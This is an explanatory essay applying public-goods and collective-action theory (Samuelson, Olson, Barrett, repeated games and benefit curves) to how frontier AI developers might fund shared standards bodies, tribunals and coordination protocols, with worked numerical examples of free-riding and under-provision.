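# Free-riding and under-provision in shared AI governance institutions

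## Shared institutions for AI developers as public goods

The companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, compete for customers, staff and computing power. They also share some needs, such as agreed ways to test a model for dangerous abilities, somewhere to settle disputes, and rules for warning one another when something goes wrong. Somebody has to pay for the institutions that meet these needs. Economists and political scientists have studied this kind of problem for decades under the names of public goods and collective action. They typically predict that a group may pay for too little of something even when all its members want it.

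If five rival developers have no common testing standard, each designs its own tests, defends them separately to customers and regulators, and has trouble comparing its results with anyone else's. A common standard would save all five some of that work, but it needs staff, computing time and regular revision. Once it is public, a developer that paid nothing can apply it just as well as one that paid a fifth of the bill, so each would prefer that the other four pay. In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a similar shared project, a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

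### What the institutions do

A tribunal or arbitration panel rules on complaints between developers, such as a claim that one of them broke a joint commitment or misused confidential test results. The parties to a case benefit most directly, but developers that never appear before the tribunal also benefit, because its existence makes developers' promises more credible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, points out that even a company that wants to cooperate cannot credibly promise to maintain its safety standards unless someone outside can enforce the promise.

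A standards body writes tests for models and sets the thresholds they should meet. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), common technical standards make results comparable and open to audit. This helps developers as well as their customers, insurers and regulators, and anyone an unsafe model might harm.

Coordination protocols are standing rules for what developers tell one another and do together. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* lists several things they could cover. Reports of incidents and near-misses let companies learn from one another's failures, shared research avoids duplicate work, and pooled computing power allows heavier safety testing and especially helps smaller developers. In a small precedent from 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal evaluations on the other's public models, partly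 to show that rivals could work together on safety.

### Rivalry, exclusion and free-riding

Two properties decide whether people will pay for a good voluntarily. A good is rival in use if one person's use of it leaves less for others, as with a grain of rice. It is excludable if its supplier can keep non-payers out. *Public Goods*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, credits the first criterion to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1954 and the second to Richard Musgrave in 1959. Together they give four kinds of good:

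| | Rival in use | Non-rival in use |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: an hour of a test engineer's time | Club good: a certification mark for paying members only |
| **Non-excludable** | Common-pool resource: hearing dates at a free, overbooked tribunal | Public good: a published testing standard |

Technology, law and the owner's decisions can move a good from one category to another. CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures*, a chapter of a free economics textbook, uses the textbook itself as an example, since its publishers could charge for access but choose not to. For that reason, CORE Econ treats non-rivalry as the primary feature of a public good and calls a club good an "excludable public good". This terminology matters for AI governance because developers could run many of their shared institutions either openly or as clubs for paying members only.

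Free-riding means benefiting from a shared institution while leaving others to support it. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives three conditions that tend to produce it: each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, a member probably loses more by contributing than it gets back, and one member's choice has little effect on what the rest do. Either some members contribute while others free-ride, and too little is produced, or nobody contributes and nothing is produced. The second outcome is easy to overlook in AI governance because when nobody founds an institution, no one is visibly free-riding on it.

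Pure coordination problems are easier to solve than free-riding problems. If five developers only have to agree on a format for incident reports, and none cares much which one they choose, each just needs to know what the others use and then has no reason to deviate. Getting them to pay someone to receive, check and circulate the reports year after year is harder. Most coordination protocols involve both problems, so easy agreement on the rules is weak evidence that anyone will fund their upkeep.

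The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the incentive to free-ride with a two-person game that applies directly to two developers. In the developers' version, a shared institution costs 150 and is worth 100 to each. If they split the bill, each gets 100 − 75 = 25. If only one pays, it gets −50 and the other gets 100. If neither pays, both get 0. A developer that doesn't pay gets 100 instead of 25 if the other is willing to pay, and 0 instead of −50 if the other isn't. Not paying is better either way, so neither pays, although both would prefer 25 to 0.

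That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own choice. A Nash equilibrium is not necessarily good for the players.

### Samuelson's condition and Olson's argument

Most institutions do not come as a single item to buy or leave. Developers can fund a standards body lavishly or barely, and the interesting question is how much. Some notation helps. There are n developers. Developer i contributes gᵢ dollars, and the contributions add up to the provision G:

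G = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ

Each developer receives a benefit b(G), also in dollars, that depends on the total G and not on who paid, so developer i's net gain is b(G) − gᵢ. The marginal benefit b′(G) is what one more dollar of provision is worth to one developer. For simplicity, all developers here value the institution equally; if they did not, each would have its own benefit function bᵢ(G).

How large should G be? Samuelson answered in 1954, in a paper that, as Pickhardt noted in *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"* (2009), took up just two and a half pages. With a private good, each buyer weighs the price against the benefit to that buyer alone. With a public good everyone uses the same unit, so the benefits have to be added up before anyone compares them with the cost. Theodore Bergstrom's lecture notes *Public Goods and Private Goods* illustrate this with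 two flatmates, Cecil and Dorothy, who are choosing how big a flat to rent. They should go on adding space until what the last bit is worth to Cecil plus what it is worth to Dorothy just equals its cost. For developers, with provision measured in dollars, the condition is:

b₁′(G) + b₂′(G) + … + bₙ′(G) = 1, or n × b′(G) = 1 when all are alike

Suppose the five developers already spend $40 million a year on their standard, and a further $1 million would be worth $500,000 to each. The combined benefit is $2.5 million, so by Samuelson's condition they should spend it. But a developer that paid the $1 million alone would lose $500,000. Acting on its own, it would stop spending much earlier, at the point where b′(G) = 1.

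A well-informed planner could use Samuelson's condition to decide how much of a shared institution to provide, but the condition gives developers no reason to fund that amount. The planner also may not be well informed, because only the developers know what the institution is worth to them, and a developer that expects its bill to rise with its stated benefit will understate that benefit.

The economist Mancur Olson turned the same logic on groups. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, asked how far individuals who share an interest will find it worth their while to bear the costs of organising for it. Political scientists had tended to assume that a common interest was enough to produce common action. Olson argued that a member compares the cost of contributing with its own share of the group's gain and ignores the rest. Write V(G) for the benefit to the whole group and F for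 the fraction of it that one member receives. That member will pay until:

F × V′(G) = 1

With n equal developers, each developer's share of the group's benefit, F, is 1/n. If there are five, each stops contributing when another dollar would still bring the group five dollars in benefits.

Olson concluded that large groups fall further short than small ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an earlier version of this idea from David Hume, who argued that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each sees that the project would end if he defaulted, while a thousand people could not. If the good is truly non-rival, the shortfall widens because a larger group raises the amount worth providing, not because each member's share is diluted. A sixth developer that adopts a published standard takes nothing away from the first five, so b(G) does not shrink for anyone and there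 is no reason for existing funding to fall. But the amount worth providing grows because six companies now benefit.

Frontier AI has few developers, which makes free-riding less likely on Olson's account. Five companies can watch one another, and if one stops paying, the rest will notice and may stop too. This weakens the third condition for free-riding. Olson also described a "privileged group", in which at least one member has so much at stake that it will provide the good even if nobody else helps. He also thought that organisations could offer benefits only to members, as when a trade union offers them cheaper insurance.

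### Two optima and two measures of the gap

The best provision depends on whose benefits go into the sum. The joint optimum is the provision that maximises the developers' combined benefit minus cost, n × b(G) − G, and Samuelson's condition for the n developers picks it out. But if a testing standard prevents an accident, people who have never dealt with any of the five companies benefit as well. Economists call such effects on outsiders externalities. Write B(G) for the benefit to everyone else. The social optimum then satisfies:

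n × b′(G) + B′(G) = 1

When outsiders gain from the institution, the social optimum lies above the joint optimum. Even if five developers eliminated free-riding among themselves, they would still spend too little from the public's point of view. The social optimum can also lie below the joint optimum. For example, a coordination protocol that helped rivals keep prices up would make the marginal benefit to outsiders, B′(G), negative, and the amount that suits the developers would then be too much for everyone else.

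The level of provision that is best for the industry and the level that is best for the public can both be higher than what developers now provide. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a legal and economic study of frontier AI, argues that an insurance mandate might raise both expected public welfare and the industry's profits, because every developer would lose the public's trust after an AI accident comparable to the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. The two levels may still differ, because developers consider the trust they would lose but have less reason to consider the harm to victims.

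Nash provision is the total that the developers contribute when none can gain by changing only its own contribution. Two measures describe how far it falls short of the optimum. The provision ratio is Nash provision divided by the optimum, and the surplus loss is the net benefit lost to the shortfall. Suppose voluntary funding of the standard stops at $20 million when the joint optimum is $100 million, a provision ratio of 0.2. If the missing $80 million would have brought the five developers $100 million in combined benefits, the surplus loss is $20 million. If it would have brought them $300 million, the loss is $220 million, but the ratio is still 0.2. A low ratio is therefore a poor guide to how much the shortfall matters, and neither measure can be interpreted without knowing which optimum it refers to.

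### Is AI safety a public good?

All of this assumes that the good in question is a public good, and many writers on AI policy say that safety is one. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that the benefits of a safety measure spread well beyond the company that pays for it. Each company or state can therefore hope to rely on the others' efforts, and total investment ends up below the social optimum. Safety knowledge is also hard to keep exclusive. A method for inspecting the inside of a model may stay secret for a while, but it eventually influences practice elsewhere. The paper also describes practical uses for the framing, which gives governments a reason to coordinate and spend public money, and points to precedents in climate and health policy.

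People use the phrase "public good" to mean different things. Blomquist and colleagues compare four statements from 2024. For the scientists who met in Venice that September, the public good was safety protocols and the means of verifying them. It was scientific understanding in the Manhattan Declaration, the capacity to govern AI in a Chinese working report, and several of these at once for a United Nations advisory body. Much of what goes into safety work, including computing power, funding and skilled staff, is not a public good because it is both rival and excludable.

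AI models also fit the definition of a public good poorly. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) classes language models as "quasi-public" goods, because one model can serve millions of people at almost no extra cost while its owner can still refuse access. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) criticizes a "subsidized club good that looks like a public good", to which volunteers contribute and which private firms then control. Neither point refutes the case for treating safety as a public good, since a model and a method for testing it are separate things. But private control of models can limit the use of a public testing standard, because anyone may read the test but only the owner can let an outsider run it on an unreleased model.

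A harder objection is that safety and capability are difficult to separate. Work that makes a model more reliable also makes it a better product, and tools for understanding a model may help a rival improve its own. A developer will fund such work itself and prefer not to share it. Blomquist and colleagues call this overlap the "safety-capability paradox", but they also list work that is easier to separate from capability, including testing protocols, monitoring tools and incident response procedures, and they find strong public-good features in shared governance practices. The public-goods framing therefore suits institutions that developers might fund together better than it suits "AI safety" as a whole.

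*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to adopt them. Developing and publishing a method creates a public good, but applying it to one's own model is a private act with effects on outsiders, an externality. A shared fund does not obviously help with that. Still, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated their own safety frameworks in 2025, mostly as voluntary initiatives. This is evidence against the bleakest prediction, that no developer does anything, but publishing a framework takes far less effort than carrying it out.

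The Oxford Martin paper's main worry follows from the same distinction. People now reasonably expect the leading developers and states to make their systems safe. Blomquist and colleagues warn that if safety becomes a good that all of humanity must provide, this accountability may give way to a general duty that nobody in particular can be blamed for neglecting. The framing could even reduce private investment, if companies expect to pay the full cost of any advance and then have to share it. The danger seems greatest where the language of public goods leaves unclear who owes what. If five named companies each owe a stated sum, a defaulter is easier to identify, but the payment should not be accepted as a substitute for what each company must do to its own models. Blomquist and colleagues advise matching the remedy to the problem, and not spending years negotiating agreements over measures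 that a single organisation could carry out alone.

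## Why developers give nothing when benefits are linear

The simplest way to put numbers on the funding problem is to assume that every dollar a shared institution receives is worth as much as the dollar before it. Economists call this the linear public goods game. Each of n developers has a budget w, which it can keep or spend on the institution. If developer i contributes gᵢ and the contributions add up to G, that developer ends up with:

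w − gᵢ + mG

The marginal return, m, is what a developer gets back from each dollar it contributes. Because the institution is non-rival, the same dollar also brings m to every other developer, for a total of nm across all n developers. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes the same game among four farmers who can each contribute $10 to an irrigation project. Each contribution brings $8 to every farmer, including the one who made it, so m is 0.8. If all four contributed, each would gain a net $22, but a farmer who cares only about money does not contribute, because he would get back only $8 of his own $10.

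### The game played once

A developer that contributes one more dollar keeps one dollar less and gains m dollars in benefit from the institution, so its earnings change by m − 1. If m is below 1, its earnings fall, and they fall by the same amount however much the others give, because m − 1 does not depend on G. Giving nothing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the others do.

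For the group, add up the earnings of all n developers:

nw − G + nmG = nw + (nm − 1)G

If nm is above 1, this total grows with every dollar contributed, so the joint optimum is for every developer to give its whole budget. If nm is below 1, the total shrinks with every dollar, so the joint optimum is zero, which is what the developers give anyway. Free-riding is a problem only when m lies between 1/n and 1, because each dollar then returns more than a dollar to the group but less than a dollar to the developer who gives it.

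Take five developers with $100 million each and a marginal return of 0.4. Each dollar contributed is worth $2 to the group and 40 cents to the company that gave it. One developer's earnings, in millions of dollars, depend on how many of the other four give their whole budgets:

| Others that give | It gives $100 million | It gives nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 140 |
| 2 | 120 | 180 |
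| 3 | 160 | 220 |
| 4 | 200 | 260 |

In every row, a developer earns $60 million more by keeping its money than by giving it. So no developer gives, Nash provision is zero, and each developer earns $100 million. If all five gave everything, each would earn $200 million. The provision ratio is zero, and the surplus loss is $500 million across the five developers.

With m at 0.15, by contrast, five full contributions would leave each developer with $75 million, so all five would be better off contributing nothing. Their refusal could still harm the public. If each dollar also brought 50 cents of benefit to outsiders, its total value would be $1.25, and full funding would be socially optimal. An agreement among the developers would not solve this problem, because none of them would want one.

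### Why the budget fixes the size of the gap

Samuelson's condition is met when another dollar of provision is worth exactly one dollar to the whole group. In the example, another dollar is worth $2 at every level of provision, so the condition is never met, and the optimum is for developers to contribute their entire budgets. The surplus loss is (nm − 1)nw, or $500 million. If each developer had $200 million instead of $100 million, the loss would double to $1 billion without any change to the institution. The $500 million therefore reflects an assumption about budgets as much as any merit of the institution.

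The linear game therefore suits small institutions better than large ones. If a secretariat that handles incident reports has four staff, a fifth may well be as useful as the fourth. A standards body's five-hundredth million dollars is much less likely to do as much good as its first. For a small institution, w is best read as the most that each developer could usefully give, rather than everything it has. With w at $1 million, the same m of 0.4 gives a surplus loss of $5 million. Once each extra dollar brings less benefit as the institution grows, the optimum can fall below the budget, and developers may give something voluntarily.

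The linear game also exaggerates how abruptly the joint optimum changes with m. If m rises from 0.19 to 0.21, the optimum for the five developers jumps from nothing to $500 million, yet giving nothing at 0.21 loses them only $25 million in surplus.

### One developer that pays for everyone

Developers will not all value an institution equally. A developer that sells mostly to banks and hospitals may gain far more from a recognised testing standard than one that sells entertainment. Let mᵢ be developer i's own marginal return. The earlier argument applies to each developer separately, so developer i gives its whole budget if mᵢ is above 1 and nothing if mᵢ is below 1. Full funding is jointly best if the five returns add up to more than 1.

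Suppose one developer has a return of 1.2 and the other four stay at 0.4. The first gives its $100 million and ends up with $120 million, compared with $100 million if it gave nothing. The others give nothing and end up with $140 million each. Olson called this kind of group privileged. The result also fits his remark that small groups tend towards the "exploitation" of the great by the small, because the developer that values the standard most ends up with the least.

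A privileged group funds its institution, but only in part. Provision here is $100 million out of a possible $500 million, a ratio of 0.2, and the surplus loss is $720 million. The loss is larger than in the original example, where nobody paid, because the institution is now worth more and most of it is still missing. The condition for having a willing payer is also hard to meet when the developers are alike. Five equal developers each have a return above 1 only if a dollar given to the institution is worth more than $5 to the group.

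The original five developers, each with a return of 0.4, form what Olson called an intermediate group. No member gains enough to provide the good alone, but the group is small enough for each to notice what the others do. Olson thought such a group might provide the good, but only with some coordination or organisation. The developers can't coordinate in this way when the game is played once, because none of them can respond to what the others did.

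### Repeating the game

Dues to a standards body are normally annual, so developers can make their payments conditional on what the others have paid before. Suppose all five agree to what game theorists call a grim trigger, under which each gives its full budget every year until anyone defaults, and then all stop giving forever.

Whether the threat works depends on how much the developers care about the future. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a dollar that arrives next year. A developer that keeps paying earns nmw every year. One that defaults earns w + m(n − 1)w in the year of the default, while the others are still paying, and only w in each year after that. It gains (1 − m)w once and loses (nm − 1)w in every later year. Those later losses are worth δ/(1 − δ) times one year's loss today, so paying is at least as good as defaulting when:

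(1 − m)w ≤ (nm − 1)w × δ/(1 − δ)

Cancelling w and solving for δ gives:

δ ≥ (1 − m) / (m(n − 1))

In the example, a developer that defaults gains $60 million at once and loses $100 million every year after that. Deterring default therefore requires a discount factor of at least 0.6/1.6, or 0.375. A company that discounts next year's money by 10% has a factor of about 0.9, so ordinary impatience would not lead it to default. The threat is also believable in the narrow sense that, once everybody else has stopped paying for good, no single developer gains by starting again.

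No punishment within this game is harsher than stopping contributions forever, so gentler punishments require more patience. *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs* (2019) analyses a game with the same five players and the same return, including a family of forgiving strategies it calls "generous". Its formula gives a minimum discount factor of about 0.71 for these strategies to be an equilibrium.

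Under the formula, adding developers makes cooperation easier if m stays at 0.4, contrary to what Olson's argument suggests. Ten developers would need a factor of only 0.17, because a defaulter would forfeit the contributions of nine others instead of four. *The effect of group size on public good provision* (Pecorino, 1999) finds that when the level of provision is held fixed, the required factor can fall to zero as the group grows. If instead m shrinks as the group grows, so that each dollar contributed always yields $2 in total benefits, the required factor rises from 0.375 for five developers to 0.44 for ten. *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) concludes that theory gives no general relationship between group size and the patience required. It adds that larger groups may still cooperate less because trusting more people is riskier, and its experiments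 support this.

Developers may give nothing even in a repeated game, because such a game has many equilibria. If every developer expects the others never to pay, each one's best response is never to pay, however patient they all are. A discount factor above 0.375 makes full funding possible but does not make it likely.

### What weakens the threat

The other developers can punish a missed contribution only once they detect it. If detection takes k years, the defaulter collects its $60 million k times before the others stop contributing, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.375. δ must then be at least about 0.61 with a two-year delay and 0.72 with a three-year delay. Cash dues are easy to check if the institution publishes its accounts. Contributions in kind are much harder to check, since a developer can lend a standards body its least useful engineers or submit incident reports that omit the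 worst incidents.

Two papers on AI races reach a related conclusion about restraint in development, where being deceived does more harm. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to improve their systems. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. A grim trigger, in which each firm stops cooperating for good once the other breaks the agreement, can hold both to a safe pace. But when internal progress stays hidden until a model is released, and the risk is neither very low nor very high, the trigger works only if the delay before release is short enough. Otherwise, a firm that speeds up in secret has a lasting lead by the time its rival finds out. They suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by having an outside evaluator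 work inside the company.

More visibility does not always help, though. In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), stopping is irreversible, and very slow detection makes endless racing an equilibrium. But when firms are moderately confident that their rival is rational, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. A developer that can see its rivals' payments as they arrive might likewise prefer to pay last.

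A known end date removes the threat. Nobody pays in the final year, because there are no future payments to lose. The developers then have nothing to lose by not paying in the year before, and so on back to the first year. An uncertain end weakens the threat much less. It has the same effect as extra impatience, because the discount factor is multiplied by the chance that the arrangement survives another year. With a discount factor of 0.9, the five developers could sustain full payment if they believed the arrangement had at least a 42% chance of surviving each year.

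A developer may default if it thinks it could soon win outright, getting so far ahead that it no longer needs common standards or its rivals' goodwill. With a discount factor of 0.9 and defaults visible within a year, it would prefer to default only if it put its chance of winning in any given year above 58%. If defaults take three years to surface, about 20% is enough. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, too, a leader may prefer to keep racing when safety research is far behind, even at the risk of disaster. If one developer left, the other four could carry on and still earn $160 million each, but they would then need a discount factor of 0.5 to keep one another from defaulting.

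The punishment also hurts those who carry it out. After one developer defaults, the four loyal developers are each supposed to give up $100 million a year forever. All five would do better to forgive the default and start again, and a developer that foresees this has little reason to fear the threat. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, asked which agreements survive this temptation to forgive. He replaced the grim trigger with a milder rule, under which the defaulter pays alone for a while as the others withhold. For the agreement to survive, the punishers must do at least as well during that period as they would by forgiving at once.

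In the example, each punisher would earn $140 million while the defaulter paid alone, but $200 million if everyone resumed paying, so the punishers would forgive the defaulter. With only three developers, full cooperation would be worth $120 million each, so the punishers would prefer to carry out the punishment. In the terms used here, Barrett's limit is n ≤ 1 + 1/m, or 3.5 when m is 0.4, so five developers are too many, however patient they are. Five would meet the limit if m were 0.25 or less, but then full funding would gain them at most $125 million together instead of $500 million. Barrett drew the same conclusion about treaties between states, that full cooperation among many is sustainable only when there is little to gain from it.

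His second model assumes that developers who sign an agreement always keep it. With the example's numbers, three sign. They give $300 million in total and earn $120 million each, while the two outsiders earn $220 million each. No signatory leaves, because the other two would then stop paying, and no outsider joins, because its earnings would drop to $160 million. The provision ratio rises from zero to 0.6, and the surplus loss falls to $200 million.

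Barrett's limit depends on all-or-nothing choices and on everyone joining in the punishment. *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (2009) shows that when countries can choose any level of effort, an efficient agreement can survive renegotiation if they are patient enough. One way to achieve this is to limit how many parties may punish. Suppose only two of the five developers withhold for a year while the defaulter and the other two pay. The two punishers earn $220 million each, more than the $200 million they earn when everyone pays, so they have no wish to forgive early. The defaulter earns only $120 million that year, and this $80 million loss offsets its original $60 million gain if the discount factor is at least 0.75. The other two developers also earn only $120 million each, although they never defaulted, and may reasonably object.

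Barrett notes that where firms may legally cooperate, they can sign a contract that a court will enforce, so their agreement need not enforce itself. States mostly lack this option. His limit on self-enforcing agreements therefore matters most for developers that could lawfully sign a contract but rely on pledges instead. Barrett finds his reasoning less compelling where the law forbids firms to cooperate, because it assumes that they can negotiate openly.

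## How much developers give when benefits diminish

A standards body's first million dollars might fund a usable test for a model's most dangerous abilities, while its fiftieth million might only slightly refine that test. When each extra dollar brings less benefit than the one before, developers that would give nothing in the linear game may give something, because a company can gain more from the early dollars than it gives, even if it is the only contributor. How far voluntary funding falls short then depends on how soon developers stop giving.

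### Where developers stop and where they should stop

A developer acting alone stops giving when another dollar is worth exactly a dollar to it:

b′(G) = 1

By Samuelson's condition, the group should keep spending until:

n × b′(G) = 1

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* derives the same two conditions for people whose combined effort keeps a computer system running. With five developers, spending should continue until another dollar is worth only 20 cents to each, but voluntary funding stops when another dollar is still worth a dollar to each. The shortfall is the extra spending needed to lower the marginal benefit from a dollar to 20 cents, and it is small if the marginal benefit falls steeply.

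The first condition determines the total but not how developers split it. Suppose b′(G) reaches 1 at $10 million. It is then an equilibrium for five developers to give $2 million each, and also for one to give $10 million and the other four nothing. Each developer's best response is to top up the total to $10 million. If the others give $7 million, it gives $3 million, and if they raise their contributions to $8 million, it cuts its own to $2 million.

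Developers may give nothing even when benefits diminish. If the first dollar contributed is worth less than a dollar to each developer, b′(G) starts below 1 and nobody gives, as in the linear game.

### Three benefit curves

A logarithmic curve is the simplest to work with. Let b(G) = a ln G, with all amounts in millions of dollars and a equal to 10. Every doubling of the budget brings each developer the same extra benefit, about $6.9 million. The marginal benefit is a/G, so developers stop contributing at G = a, or $10 million, while the joint optimum is G = na, or $50 million. The missing $40 million would bring the five developers combined benefits of 50 ln 5, or about $80.5 million, so the surplus loss is about $40.5 million.

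A square-root curve, b(G) = 2a√G, flattens more slowly. Its marginal benefit is a/√G, so Nash provision is a² and the joint optimum is n²a². With five developers, Nash provision is 1/25 of the optimum, or 4%. The developers still get 36% of the combined surplus that full cooperation would bring (9a² out of 25a²), because the first dollars contributed bring far more benefit than the last ones.

With a quadratic curve, b(G) = aG − cG²/2, the first dollar is worth a to each developer, and the value of each further dollar falls at a steady rate c until it reaches zero. The marginal benefit is a − cG. Nash provision is (a − 1)/c when a is above 1, the joint optimum is (a − 1/n)/c, and the provision ratio is:

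(a − 1)/(a − 1/n)

Five developers together give 71% of the amount that would be best for the group if the first dollar is worth $3 to each of them, and 11% if it is worth $1.10. In the second case, the value of another dollar to each developer soon falls below $1, so they stop giving early.

To make the curves comparable, the table sets a and c so that voluntary funding comes to $10 million in every row.

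| Benefit to each of five developers | Nash provision ($ million) | Joint optimum ($ million) | Provision ratio | Surplus loss ($ million) | Share of surplus kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, a = 10 | 10 | 50 | 20% | 40.5 | no natural zero |
| Square root, a² = 10 | 10 | 250 | 4% | 160 | 36% |
| Quadratic, a = 3, c = 0.2 | 10 | 14 | 71% | 8 | 92% |
| Quadratic, a = 1.1, c = 0.01 | 10 | 90 | 11% | 160 | 21% |

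The logarithmic row lists no share of surplus because ln G falls without limit as G approaches zero. The formula gives the benefit of moving from one budget to another, but not of having the institution at all.

An observer who saw only the $10 million could not tell which row applied, so the developers might be $4 million or $240 million short of their joint optimum. The two measures of the gap can also give different rankings. The square-root curve and the second quadratic curve involve the same $160 million loss, but developers keep a larger share of the surplus under the curve with the lower provision ratio.

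The threat to stop paying, which can support full funding in the repeated linear game, is somewhat weaker here because some funding survives a breakdown. Suppose that in the logarithmic case all five developers agree to pay $10 million each a year, and that any default returns them to equal shares of the $10 million total. A defaulter saves its $10 million and loses only $2.2 million of benefit, because the other four still provide $40 million. It gains $7.8 million once but loses $8.1 million in each later year. The developers need a discount factor of at least 0.49, compared with 0.375 in the linear example. That is still well below the 0.9 or so of an ordinarily patient company.

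### Curvature and the number of developers

A single formula covers the logarithmic and square-root curves and many others. Let b(G) = aG^β/β, where β is below 1 and a smaller β means a more sharply bending curve. The marginal benefit is aG^(β−1). Setting it equal to 1, and then to 1/n, gives Nash provision of a^(1/(1−β)) and a joint optimum of (na)^(1/(1−β)). The provision ratio is:

n^(−1/(1−β))

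The square-root curve has β = 0.5, and the logarithmic curve is the limit as β approaches zero. When β is negative, the benefit rises towards a ceiling that no amount of spending can exceed. (The formula then produces negative values of b, but adding a constant corrects this without affecting the marginal benefit.)

| β | Ratio with 5 developers | Ratio with 10 developers |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 67% | 56% |
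| −1 | 45% | 32% |
| 0 (logarithmic) | 20% | 10% |
| 0.5 (square root) | 4% | 1% |
| 0.8 | 0.03% | 0.001% |

As β approaches 1, the curve straightens and the result approaches the zero contributions and all-or-nothing optimum of the linear game. With a at 0.4, the marginal return in the linear example, the developers provide a combined $160,000 of an optimal $4 million when β = 0.5. When β = 0.9, they provide about $105, while the optimum exceeds $1 billion, more than twice the $500 million that the five developers had to spend in the linear example.

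Doubling the number of developers halves the ratio on the logarithmic curve and lowers it from 67% to 56% at β = −3. With five developers, the ratio falls about 2,000-fold from the top of the table to the bottom. On the quadratic curve with a = 3, even an unlimited number of developers would provide 67% of the optimum. So if an institution could soon do nearly everything its members want, it hardly matters whether it has five members or fifty. The number of developers matters much more when the curve is nearly straight, because each additional beneficiary then justifies much more spending, which nobody has a reason to fund.

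The marginal cost of contributing can also rise. A developer that lends engineers to a standards body can easily spare the first few, but each additional one is harder to spare. If its cost rises with the square of its contribution, it will contribute something even when benefits are linear. Five developers then provide 20% of the optimal amount and achieve 36% of the optimal surplus, whatever the marginal return. *Incentives and Efficiency in Uncertain Collaborative Environments* (2013) finds a similar contrast in a model of joint projects. With linear costs, inefficiency can grow in proportion to the number of participants, but with quadratic costs, equilibrium welfare is at least a third of the best possible, however many take part. This bound does not hold for the pure public good considered here, where ten developers with quadratic costs would achieve only 19% of the optimal surplus.

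Varian proves that adding identical developers raises the optimal total but doesn't change the total they provide in Nash equilibrium. On the logarithmic curve, the total provided stays at $10 million when the number of developers rises from five to ten, while the optimum rises from $50 million to $100 million.

Total provision can rise a little as a group grows if people spend part of any gain on the shared good. *Decisions of Public Goods Game Through the lens of Game Theory* (Prajapati, 2025) gives the example of flatmates who each divide ten hours a week between cleaning and reading. Two flatmates clean for 4 hours in total, when 6.7 would be best for them, and each has about 5% less well-being as a result. With n flatmates, each cleans for 10/(2n + 1) hours, while the efficient amount remains 3.3 hours each. Five flatmates would clean for about 4.5 hours in total instead of 16.7, and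 their well-being would be about a fifth lower than it could be.

Sociologists have used evidence from protest movements to dispute the idea that large groups are worse at collective action. Oliver notes in *Paradox of group size* that very large constituencies in the United States, such as women and Black Americans, have produced much larger movements than small constituencies have. A larger group has more resources and more potential contributors, and a large university is more likely than a small one to have the minimum number of students needed for a demonstration. The same reasoning applies to developers if they differ from one another, because a newcomer may value the institution more than any existing member does and may be willing to fund it further.

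### Developers that value the institution differently

Suppose the five developers have logarithmic benefits with a equal to 20, 10, 10, 5 and 5, which still add up to 50. Acting alone, each developer would fund the institution up to its own value of a. The largest would stop at $20 million, where another dollar is worth only 50 cents to each of the two middle developers and 25 cents to each of the two smallest. Those four therefore pay nothing, and the largest pays the whole $20 million.

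The optimum depends only on the sum of the values, so it remains $50 million. Provision rises from 20% to 40% of the optimum, and the surplus loss falls from $40.5 million to $15.8 million. Inequality raises provision here because the developer that makes the decision takes more of the total benefit into account. If one developer had all the value, it would fund the institution at the optimal level.

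Burden-sharing is much worse. The largest developer gets 40% of the benefit and bears all of the cost. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, where "great" refers to how much a member values the good, whatever the size of the company. "Exploitation" is a little misleading, because the largest developer would spend the same $20 million if the other four did not exist. But it lacks the help from them that would make a larger institution worthwhile for all five.

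Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, work through the same case with two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. When they form an alliance, each benefits from the other's forces, so the last unit of defence each country buys is no longer worth its cost. They cut back until Big Atlantis provides what it would have provided alone and Little Atlantis provides nothing. The split is less extreme if free protection makes Little Atlantis feel richer and it spends some of the gain on defence, but Big Atlantis still pays a larger share of the cost than it receives of the benefits.

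Olson and Zeckhauser compared this prediction with NATO members' defence budgets in 1964. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, Germany 5.5%, Belgium 3.7%, Denmark 3.3% and Luxembourg 1.7%. The fit was loose, since Portugal had the second-smallest economy in the alliance and spent 7.7%. *International Security, Multiple Public Good Provisions, and The Exploitation Hypothesis* (2013) reports that countries' behaviour diverged markedly from the prediction after the Cold War ended, and argues that defence consists of several goods, which the original theory had treated as one. The prediction that a single developer will pay for everything is probably too strong for a similar reason. A company that lends staff to a standards body may gain expertise and contacts that companies that don't contribute would miss.

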